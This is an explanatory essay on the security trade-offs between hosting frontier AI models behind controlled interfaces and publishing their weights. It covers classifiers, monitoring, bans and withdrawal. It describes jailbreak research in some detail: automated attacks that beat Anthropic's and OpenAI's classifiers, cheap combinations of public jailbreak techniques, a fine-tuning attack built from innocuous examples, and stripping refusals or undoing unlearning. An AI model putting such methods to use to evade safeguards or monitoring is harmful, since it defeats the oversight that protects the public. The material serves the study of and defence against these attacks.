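# Controlled access or open weights: the security case for each way of releasing frontier AI models

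## The dispute and the argument for controlled access

Developers release frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, in two main ways. Some keep the model on computers they control and let people use it over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. Others publish the model itself, so that anyone can download, change and run it. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are the best known for this, though American and European firms do it too.

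The choice matters for security because a model that helps programmers find flaws in their own code can also help intruders find them. A developer that controls access to its model can watch for intruders and cut them off, but it loses that ability if it publishes the weights. Publishing also equips security teams, researchers and companies that would rather not depend on a supplier. Technology companies and researchers have argued for years over which effect matters more, and in July 2026 this became a public dispute among the largest American firms.

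### What a model is and what its host can see

A language model is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights (also called parameters) are the numbers that go into them. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts the next piece of a text well, and their final values determine how the model behaves. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

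To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers and calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of this requires the developer's help or knowledge, but it does require hardware. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse of these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, produced the framework together.

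A model's host is whoever runs it, which may be the developer, a cloud company or a user with her own machine. Other people use a hosted model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Every request passes through the host's computers, so the host can see what each account asks, what the model answers and how often the account comes back, and can act on what it sees. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists the available controls: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. If someone downloads the model, none of these controls apply to that copy. Even when a model is hosted, the host can't see most of what users later do with the answers.

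Some safeguards are built into a model's weights, and others run alongside the model. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks the harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have stopped. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small set of new examples, that changes the weights of a finished model. A hospital might fine-tune a model to handle medical language, and somebody else might fine-tune it to remove the refusals. A downloaded copy keeps its refusal training unless the new owner changes it, but it has a classifier's protection only if whoever hosts the copy chooses to run one.

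### Why release runs one way

Most of the downloadable models that news reports call "open source" are only open-weight, which means that anyone can download their weights. The stricter definition of open-source AI that the Open Source Initiative and others have tried to establish also requires the training code and at least a detailed account of the training data. Without these, an outsider can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Tse and colleagues treat openness as a spectrum for this reason. The weights matter most for security because they alone are enough to run the model and strip its safeguards.

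A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back, because deleting the download page doesn't remove the copies that people have already made and passed on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research, therefore treats open-weight release as irreversible. This is a reason for caution when nobody can forecast what a model will make possible, since a developer that waits can still choose either option. But waiting also withholds the benefits of openness in the meantime, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle the matter.

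*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why publishing only part of a model rarely prevents misuse while allowing good uses. Researchers at Microsoft once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code that produces text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could do anything with it. Shevlane argues that no partial knowledge of how to make something work lets the recipient achieve only good ends. His alternative relies on a model being both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool through an interface without giving them the information, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. He called this structured access, and much of today's case for controlled access is based on it.

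### From GPT-2 to the API

OpenAI faced the choice early, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) but released only a much smaller version of the model. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It also admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. Withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and allow time for a discussion, a more modest aim than keeping the technology secret.

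In May 2019 OpenAI named the policy "staged release", meaning that it would publish a family of models step by step, with time after each step to study the effects. In the second step, it published a version with 345 million parameters, up from 117 million, and gave the two larger versions to selected partners in AI and security. OpenAI thought the 345-million version was safe enough partly because many others could already train something similar. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged approach and the research partnerships worth repeating. The company eventually published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse.

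That outcome could mean that the stages gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. The evidence for it is also weaker than it looks, because a developer can see little of what people do with downloaded copies.

OpenAI offered GPT-3, a far more capable successor, only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, selling access would pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations besides big companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could afford an API. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily, because it could broaden API access gradually but could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful applications. The company reviewed each proposed application before launch, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who the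 end users were. It promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or covert political campaigns. OpenAI thus presented its safety argument alongside a commercial one, and critics of closed models have been suspicious of the pairing ever since.

### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Within three days, demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity and it had stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model. Moonshot released them on 27 July under a licence that lets people modify the model and run it locally, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. By then, officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese models, and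 American companies had begun to lobby against them.

On 24 July, 25 organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. Besides Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, they included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, the Linux Foundation, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the security company CrowdStrike. Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and prevent customers from being locked in to one supplier. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of another, as a normal technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful forms.

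The security argument takes up two paragraphs. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because outsiders can still breach or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that nobody outside the company detects. They also argue that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure, and that many independent people examining open models will find and fix more flaws, as they have in open-source software.

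OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the first list of signatories, Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By 2 August there were 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign.

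Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His larger security worry was that an authoritarian government could build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. His smaller worry was that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models might not reliably follow their developers' intentions. He thought open-weight models could be riskier in this second respect, because guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, their use is difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since legitimate American businesses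 are unlikely to be the source of the danger. He called instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter on access, competition and customer control. He disagreed with its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker with a capable enough model might move quickly, while defenders would need years to develop and distribute vaccines. He wanted to settle such questions by testing models before release.

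Amodei praised open models that lack dangerous capabilities but did not say what should happen to those that have them. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, identified this gap a few weeks later. The post reports an industry expectation that open models will have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A mandatory test has force only if a model can fail it, and for an open-weight model, failing presumably means that the developer does not release the weights.

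Both camps have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for chips. Nvidia also now owns Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot published Kimi K3. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion piece. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to closed models. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, was also preparing to list on the stock market. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was ever his goal. OpenAI belongs to both camps, since it sells closed models but also released open-weight ones in 2025 and signed the letter.

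Each company would profit if its own view prevailed, so its admissions against that interest are more informative than its slogans. Nvidia and its allies admit that publication ends the developer's control. Z.AI, which publishes weights, put its name to a framework under which developers should set stricter safety thresholds for open releases than for closed ones. Anthropic, which sells closed models, admits that a ban would not achieve its aim. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said later in the year that both kinds of model should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. The companies therefore mostly agree about the mechanics of release, but they disagree about how much a developer's control achieves while it lasts and who gains more when it ends.

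### The argument in five premises

The case for controlled access, as Shevlane, OpenAI and later writers have built it up, comes down to five premises.

1. **Some security measures work only while the developer runs the model.** Monitoring, account bans and withdrawal all need a host who is willing to use them. OpenAI (2024), in a submission to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gave an example. Working with Microsoft, it had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Had those weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware and OpenAI would never have met them. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can impose similar controls, but a user who dislikes them can take the same weights elsewhere.

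2. **Nothing built into published weights does the same job.** A downloader can often remove refusal training, and nobody can force him to run a classifier. Shevlane reviewed early techniques for making weights resist modification and judged the control of software on somebody else's computer "an uphill struggle". The premise is a claim about the state of engineering, and engineering changes. Amodei himself mentions promising work on training methods that could make open models safer. A safeguard that survived determined tampering would remove much of the reason to treat the two kinds of release differently.

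3. **Those measures prevent a meaningful share of serious misuse.** A developer may have every lever on the list and still stop few attackers. Jailbreaks may defeat the safeguards, thieves may take the weights, or the most dangerous users may avoid hosted models altogether because they know that somebody is watching. The premise does not require perfect control. A system that lets skilled state hackers through and stops a large number of amateurs would still satisfy it, provided that the amateurs could otherwise have done serious harm.

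4. **The capability is not already available without them.** The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If a comparable open-weight model is already in circulation, one more adds little. OpenAI reasoned this way about the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. The premise also has an expiry date for each capability, because open models follow closed ones after a lag. OpenAI told the government in 2024 that it expected frontier capabilities to spread widely in the end. What control buys is time, and its value depends on whether anyone uses the interval to patch software or strengthen public health.

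5. **What openness gives to scrutiny, defence and independence does not make up the difference.** Tse and colleagues set out what is on the other side of the scale: outside audits of a developer's claims, research that needs direct access to the weights, defenders who can run a model on their own machines, and work with data that must not leave the building. For Astral Codex Ten the main benefit is ownership, since only open weights let an AI truly belong to its user. Defenders of controlled access reply that an interface can recover part of this. Shevlane proposed letting approved researchers run tests on a closed model at arm's length, and a developer can offer trusted access, which gives verified security teams capabilities that it withholds from the public. How much that recovers is partly a factual question. Weighing a prevented attack against a freedom lost is not, and people who agree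 on every fact may still divide here.

If all five premises hold for a model, its developer should keep it behind a controlled interface. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report in favour of releasing models in tiers, concludes that a model nobody can release safely should stay unreleased. The argument applies only to models with dangerous capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* similarly restricts only its top tier and leaves open weights available below it. A model may also meet the fourth premise for biology but not for hacking, if an equally good hacking model is already free to download.

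A reason for a developer to withhold weights is not enough to justify a government ban on releasing them. Astral Codex Ten doubts that open weights can last but still opposes spending political effort on a pre-emptive ban. It predicts that the first serious AI-assisted crimes will be limited in scale and that governments will act quickly once they happen. This argument depends on the first crimes being limited, because a restriction passed afterwards would apply to future releases but leave existing copies in circulation.

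## Security measures that depend on running the model

The first premise is that some security measures work only while the developer runs the model. Suppose someone asks a hosted model to search an online shop's code for security flaws. She may work for the shop or be planning to rob it, and she could word the request the same way in either case. The developer can act at several points, some before the model answers and some long afterwards.

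### Accounts and limits

A host can learn more about a request from the account that sent it than from its wording. Anthropic points out that penetration testing, in which companies hire people to try to break into their systems, differs from a crime only in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A host can therefore check identities and sort accounts into tiers. Anthropic did so in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public got Fable 5, which has strict safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer, for defensive security work.

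A host can offer tiers of access because it decides which version of the service each account reaches. A downloaded model has no login and works the same way for everyone who copies it. But a host knows only what its checks reveal about its users. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

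Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can send in a given period. They slow down anyone who needs thousands of attempts to find a jailbreak or wants to attack many targets at once, but they don't stop a single harmful question. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine is limited only by their hardware.

### Classifiers at work during the answer

If the account is in good standing, an input classifier reads the request. An output classifier then reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains these classifiers. The company writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model then writes examples of permitted and prohibited conversations, and the classifiers learn from them. If a new danger appears, Anthropic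 can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the service sends it to a weaker Claude model. The shop's engineer might get help with a known flaw but not with writing code to exploit it.

None of these measures constrains someone who runs a model on their own computer. Tse and colleagues note that a local user can also leave out the labels a host can add to mark text or images as AI-made.

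### What Anthropic's own tests found

The most detailed published tests of classifiers come from Anthropic. They focus on universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. A single answer is of little use to a novice trying to make a weapon, who needs many correct answers in a row and can't tell which are wrong.

For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though participants did extract some harmful information.

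The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on automated jailbreak attempts. The model refused 14% of these without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. These figures describe the later version, while the 3,000 hours apply to the prototype.

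*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's second-generation classifiers. Further testing had shown that the first design could miss harmful content because its output classifier checked answers without the questions. The new "exchange classifier" checks both together. This takes more computation, so the team added a lighter first check that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers the model produces internally while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the host has to compute those numbers anyway.

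The team paid people to attack each design and counted an attack as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
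| Two-stage check | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly saves a lot of computing, but the gain in security is less certain because so few high-risk attacks were found. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate they would have found about four, and at the two-stage version's rate fewer than two. The result is encouraging but doesn't show that the final version is harder to break than the two-stage version. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

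The new architecture also accounts for little of the fall in wrongful refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but when they rebuilt the original design, its rate was only 0.073%.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are most affected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Biologists could barely use it, though people working on spreadsheets would hardly have noticed. In Anthropic's own testing, an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, but Fable 5 still would not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design. Its security classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". A host can nearly always make a classifier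 harder to fool by letting it refuse more requests, so a measure of how hard it is to fool is of little use without its refusal rate, and vice versa.

Jailbreaks used to give developers one more reason for reassurance because they tended to make models less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues ran two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. But in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models and found that this loss shrinks as models improve. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting lost under 8%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on the loss when arguing that a model is safe.

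### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has broken the safeguards of every system it has examined. Computer Weekly reported that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations.

In February 2026 UK AISI announced a fully automated attack, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, that beat both Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. On harmful biology questions not used to optimise the attack, Anthropic's model gave answers containing on average 68% of the technical details graders looked for, after some extra prompting, and OpenAI's gave answers containing 76%. The computing cost a few hundred dollars, but the expertise was much harder to obtain. The method took months to develop, and a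 researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help.

The attack also took 660,000 requests against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, using accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. UK AISI thinks an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many flags. The test therefore shows that a classifier alone can fail against a skilled attacker, but not how well the whole service would have resisted the attack. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers will be enough and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures.

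Testers still find jailbreaks for newer models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Accounts of Fable 5 differ. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, writes that UK AISI jailbroke the model in single exchanges within hours and in longer tasks within days. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if UK AISI's jailbreak worked only on a narrow range of requests.

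Attacks by experts show what is possible, but a criminal with an ordinary budget may not be able to match them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, tested what such a criminal could do in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways chosen by an experienced tester. They tried these combinations on four leading closed models, using 360 harmful requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

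The random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations produced 385 and 231. Neither set produced any for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team estimates that an attacker using its toolkit would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one for either of the other two models would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists at all.

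Finding no universal jailbreak in this test is only limited evidence that a model has none. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are the most effective kind against well-defended systems, and it tested only chat, not models acting on their own over many steps. It also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which UK AISI had jailbroken within six hours, though OpenAI may have fixed that flaw before this test. The automated grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human graders identified, so an attack that worked on nine requests in ten could have scored below the 75% threshold.

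The gap between the companies is too wide for these flaws to explain. All four developers control the interfaces to their models, yet two of the models were easy to break with techniques that the other two companies already defend against. Running a model gives a developer the means to protect it, but the developer still has to use them. Attackers can also choose among companies, so strict defenses at one may only lead them to use another company's less protected model.

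A later tracker from the safety startup Gray Swan covers newer models, though it mostly measures how models behave as autonomous agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, and safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

### Logs, false alarms and bans

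A host that stores conversations can study them later and notice patterns that no single request reveals. RAND (2026), the American research organisation, makes this central to its strategy against AI-assisted biological weapons, because requests that look harmless individually can together form a clear warning sign. For example, someone planning to rob an online shop might ask about its code on Monday, its payment provider on Tuesday and ways to erase server records on Wednesday. Only someone who sees all three requests has much reason to worry.

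Later analysis also helps with false positives, which can far outnumber correct flags when harmful conversations are rare, even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose a host handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

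A second, more careful check that passes 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones would leave about 90 true flags and 100 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct, and a small team could read all 190 in a day. Together, the two checks would miss about ten of the 100 harmful conversations, half of them at each stage.

The second check removes false alarms well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flag the same toxicology homework, most of the 10,000 false alarms will remain. Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgements of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason they combined a probe with a classifier. In their final version, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the service refused 0.05% of all traffic. On 10 million requests a day,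 that would be 5,000 refusals, most of them presumably mistakes if real misuse is as rare as in the example.

A host can tolerate that many mistakes when it only blocks an answer, since the user can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. But it would be indefensible to close an account or call the police over one flag. Records of the whole account make that decision easier. If someone makes 20 harmful attempts and the classifier has a 95% chance of catching each one, they have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, but they also set off about 19 flags. A harmless user with 20 conversations has about one chance in 5,000 of setting off two or more. These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors cluster, because a toxicologist will be flagged repeatedly for similar questions and a criminal who has bought a working jailbreak may never be flagged. Even so, the host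 can learn far more from the account history than from any single conversation.

With that evidence, the host can ban the account and pass what it knows to the authorities. Anthropic did this after finding people who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A banned user can open another account or try another company, so RAND wants companies, agencies and governments to share warning signs. This would require infrastructure that none of them can build alone.

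When someone runs a model on her own machine, the evidence in her conversations stays there. The police may find it if they seize the computer, but by then they must already suspect her for some other reason.

### Repair and withdrawal

The measures so far deal with users one at a time. A host can also change the service for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around its safeguards that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the government learned of this, it issued the order of 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users. During the suspension the company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags more routine coding requests than the old one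 did. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

It isn't clear that the jailbreak justified such a response. CNAS reports that the administration relied on what it called a "highly credible trusted partner", and the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute in late June. Anthropic later wrote that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the danger, with options ranging from patching a single flaw to cutting off public access.

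That requires a common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed one, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The measure scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The forum is still collecting comments on the measure and advises against relying on it yet. Developers also make some repairs before release. Before launching Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic had government testers in the United States and Britain examine several versions of its classifiers so that it could fix the weaknesses they found.

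The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user by updating one service. Tse and colleagues point out that fixes to an open-weight model reach only those who choose to adopt them. Owners of ordinary software usually want security updates, because the flaws expose them to attack. But a model that fails to refuse harmful requests mostly endangers other people, and the users who worry the developer most have strong reason to keep the old version. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and told Moonshot. Moonshot could fix its own service or train its next model better, but it could not repair or withdraw the copies that people had already downloaded.

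### Who controls the interface in harder cases

So far the developer has either run the model or handed it over. Many real arrangements fall somewhere in between.

Some business customers, such as law firms and hospitals, want a closed model whose host deletes their prompts and answers as soon as the model has replied. The host still controls the interface, so it can check identities, limit request rates, repair its classifiers and withdraw the model. The classifiers can still stop an answer, because they need the text only while the model is writing. But without stored text, the host can't do the analysis across conversations that UK AISI and RAND consider essential. It could recover part of this by counting the flags on each account without keeping the text. Because the limit is set by contract, the host can change it for future conversations.

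Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading data, while the developer keeps the weights and runs the resulting model. The developer can inspect the data, test the new model, keep running its classifiers and delete the model if necessary. But the customer gains some influence over the weights, and inspection has limits. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), from researchers at UK AISI and the University of Oxford, describes an attack on OpenAI's service in which every training example was innocuous on its own. The resulting model answered harmful multiple-choice questions, and the attack also evaded a stronger monitoring system that the researchers had built. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than writing usable instructions, so the test doesn't show how much practical help a criminal could get this way. The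 researchers recommend defences that look at many examples together, which requires a host that can see them all.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, but few people own the hardware to run it. Most users therefore reach it through a host, which may be Moonshot or a cloud company that downloaded the weights. The host has all the powers described above, but Moonshot has them only over its own service.

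The first premise needs correcting here, because the measures depend on whoever runs the model, and that need not be the developer. As long as a model needs expensive machines, publishing its weights leaves some supervision possible, but divides it among companies that compete for customers and may set very different rules. FAR.AI's results show how uneven safeguards can be even among four wealthy developers, and nothing obliges a small hosting company to match the best of them. A group with enough money and skill can also rent bare machines and run the model through its own interface. The cloud company may then know who pays the bill without seeing a single prompt. Third-party hosts can therefore restrain casual users much better than well-funded groups, and cheaper hardware would weaken even their restraint on casual users.

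Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without the developer's classifiers or rate limits, and without an account that the developer could ban. The developer can still fix, monitor or shut down its own service, but this doesn't affect the stolen copy. The thief still needs the hardware to run the model, and if he keeps the copy to himself, far fewer people can misuse it than if the developer had published the weights. But a thief who can steal from a leading AI company is likely to be more dangerous than the average person who downloads open weights, and the developer may not know that the copy exists.

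## Safeguards that can be built into published weights

The second premise is that no safeguard built into published weights can replace a developer who runs the model. When people can use a model only through an interface, its safeguards only have to withstand their requests. Once the weights are public, the safeguards also have to withstand people who can privately retrain the model, edit its weights or change the program that runs it, for as long as they like. Tse and colleagues add that a single success can be enough, because whoever removes a model's safeguards can share the altered copy with many others.

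A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, and responsible hosting companies may welcome it, but users who don't want it can leave it off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves such filters out of its survey of safeguards for open models. It sorts the remaining methods into five groups that follow the life of a model: choosing the training data, training the model to forget dangerous material or resist tampering, testing what tampering can bring out, releasing in stages, and tracing copies afterwards. Only the first two groups put a barrier inside the weights. Casper and colleagues don't expect any such barrier to be absolute, since fine-tuning on enough data can undo it. A developer can only hope to make removing the barrier so laborious that few people manage it.

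Researchers therefore measure a safeguard by how much fine-tuning it withstands. They count the fine-tuning in steps, each a slight adjustment to the weights based on a small batch of text, or in tokens, the words and parts of words in that text.

### Refusal training

Developers usually add refusals late, after the model has learned most of what it knows, by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds to such requests but doesn't remove the knowledge behind the answers, so someone with the weights can bring the answers back with little further training. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to remove safeguards. He searched for the labels that uploaders use, so his count may include near-copies of the same model, and it doesn't measure how many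 people use the models for harm.

Owners can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can have this effect, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model only to handle medical language might also make it less cautious.

A separate problem is that some models refuse too little even before anyone tampers with them. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is an example. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, gave it 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks they set from ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript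 engine into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a harsher result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. The two sets of results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like those from ExploitBench, didn't announce a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 does have safeguards, then, but they seem to respond mainly to stated intent, which an attacker can leave out. (Willingness to help is also not the same as ability: Kimi K3 never achieved ExploitBench's most severe outcome in a joint American and British test,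 according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.)

Z.AI could fix this weakness in its next model by training it to refuse more. But part of the gap with the American models comes from their hosts' classifiers. CAISI tested those models with the classifiers on and GLM-5.2 without any, because that is how each would normally reach a user. It didn't test a copy of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and it describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Better refusal training would improve GLM's results on the same tests and stop some casual misuse, but it would do little against someone prepared to remove the refusals.

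### Unlearning and training against tampering

A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. The developer collects texts on the dangerous subject and on harmless ones, then trains the model until it handles the dangerous subject badly and the harmless ones as well as before. One method, RMU, pushes the numbers the model computes internally for the dangerous texts in a random direction. Another, circuit breaking, pushes those numbers away from their original values until they no longer carry the same information.

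These methods can work well until someone changes the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that circuit breaking suppressed sensitive biology knowledge about as well as the best alternative tested, but fine-tuning the model on Wikipedia text quickly undid it. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to find dangerous material. Unlearning probably leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and hides it with a shallow change that almost any further training can disrupt.

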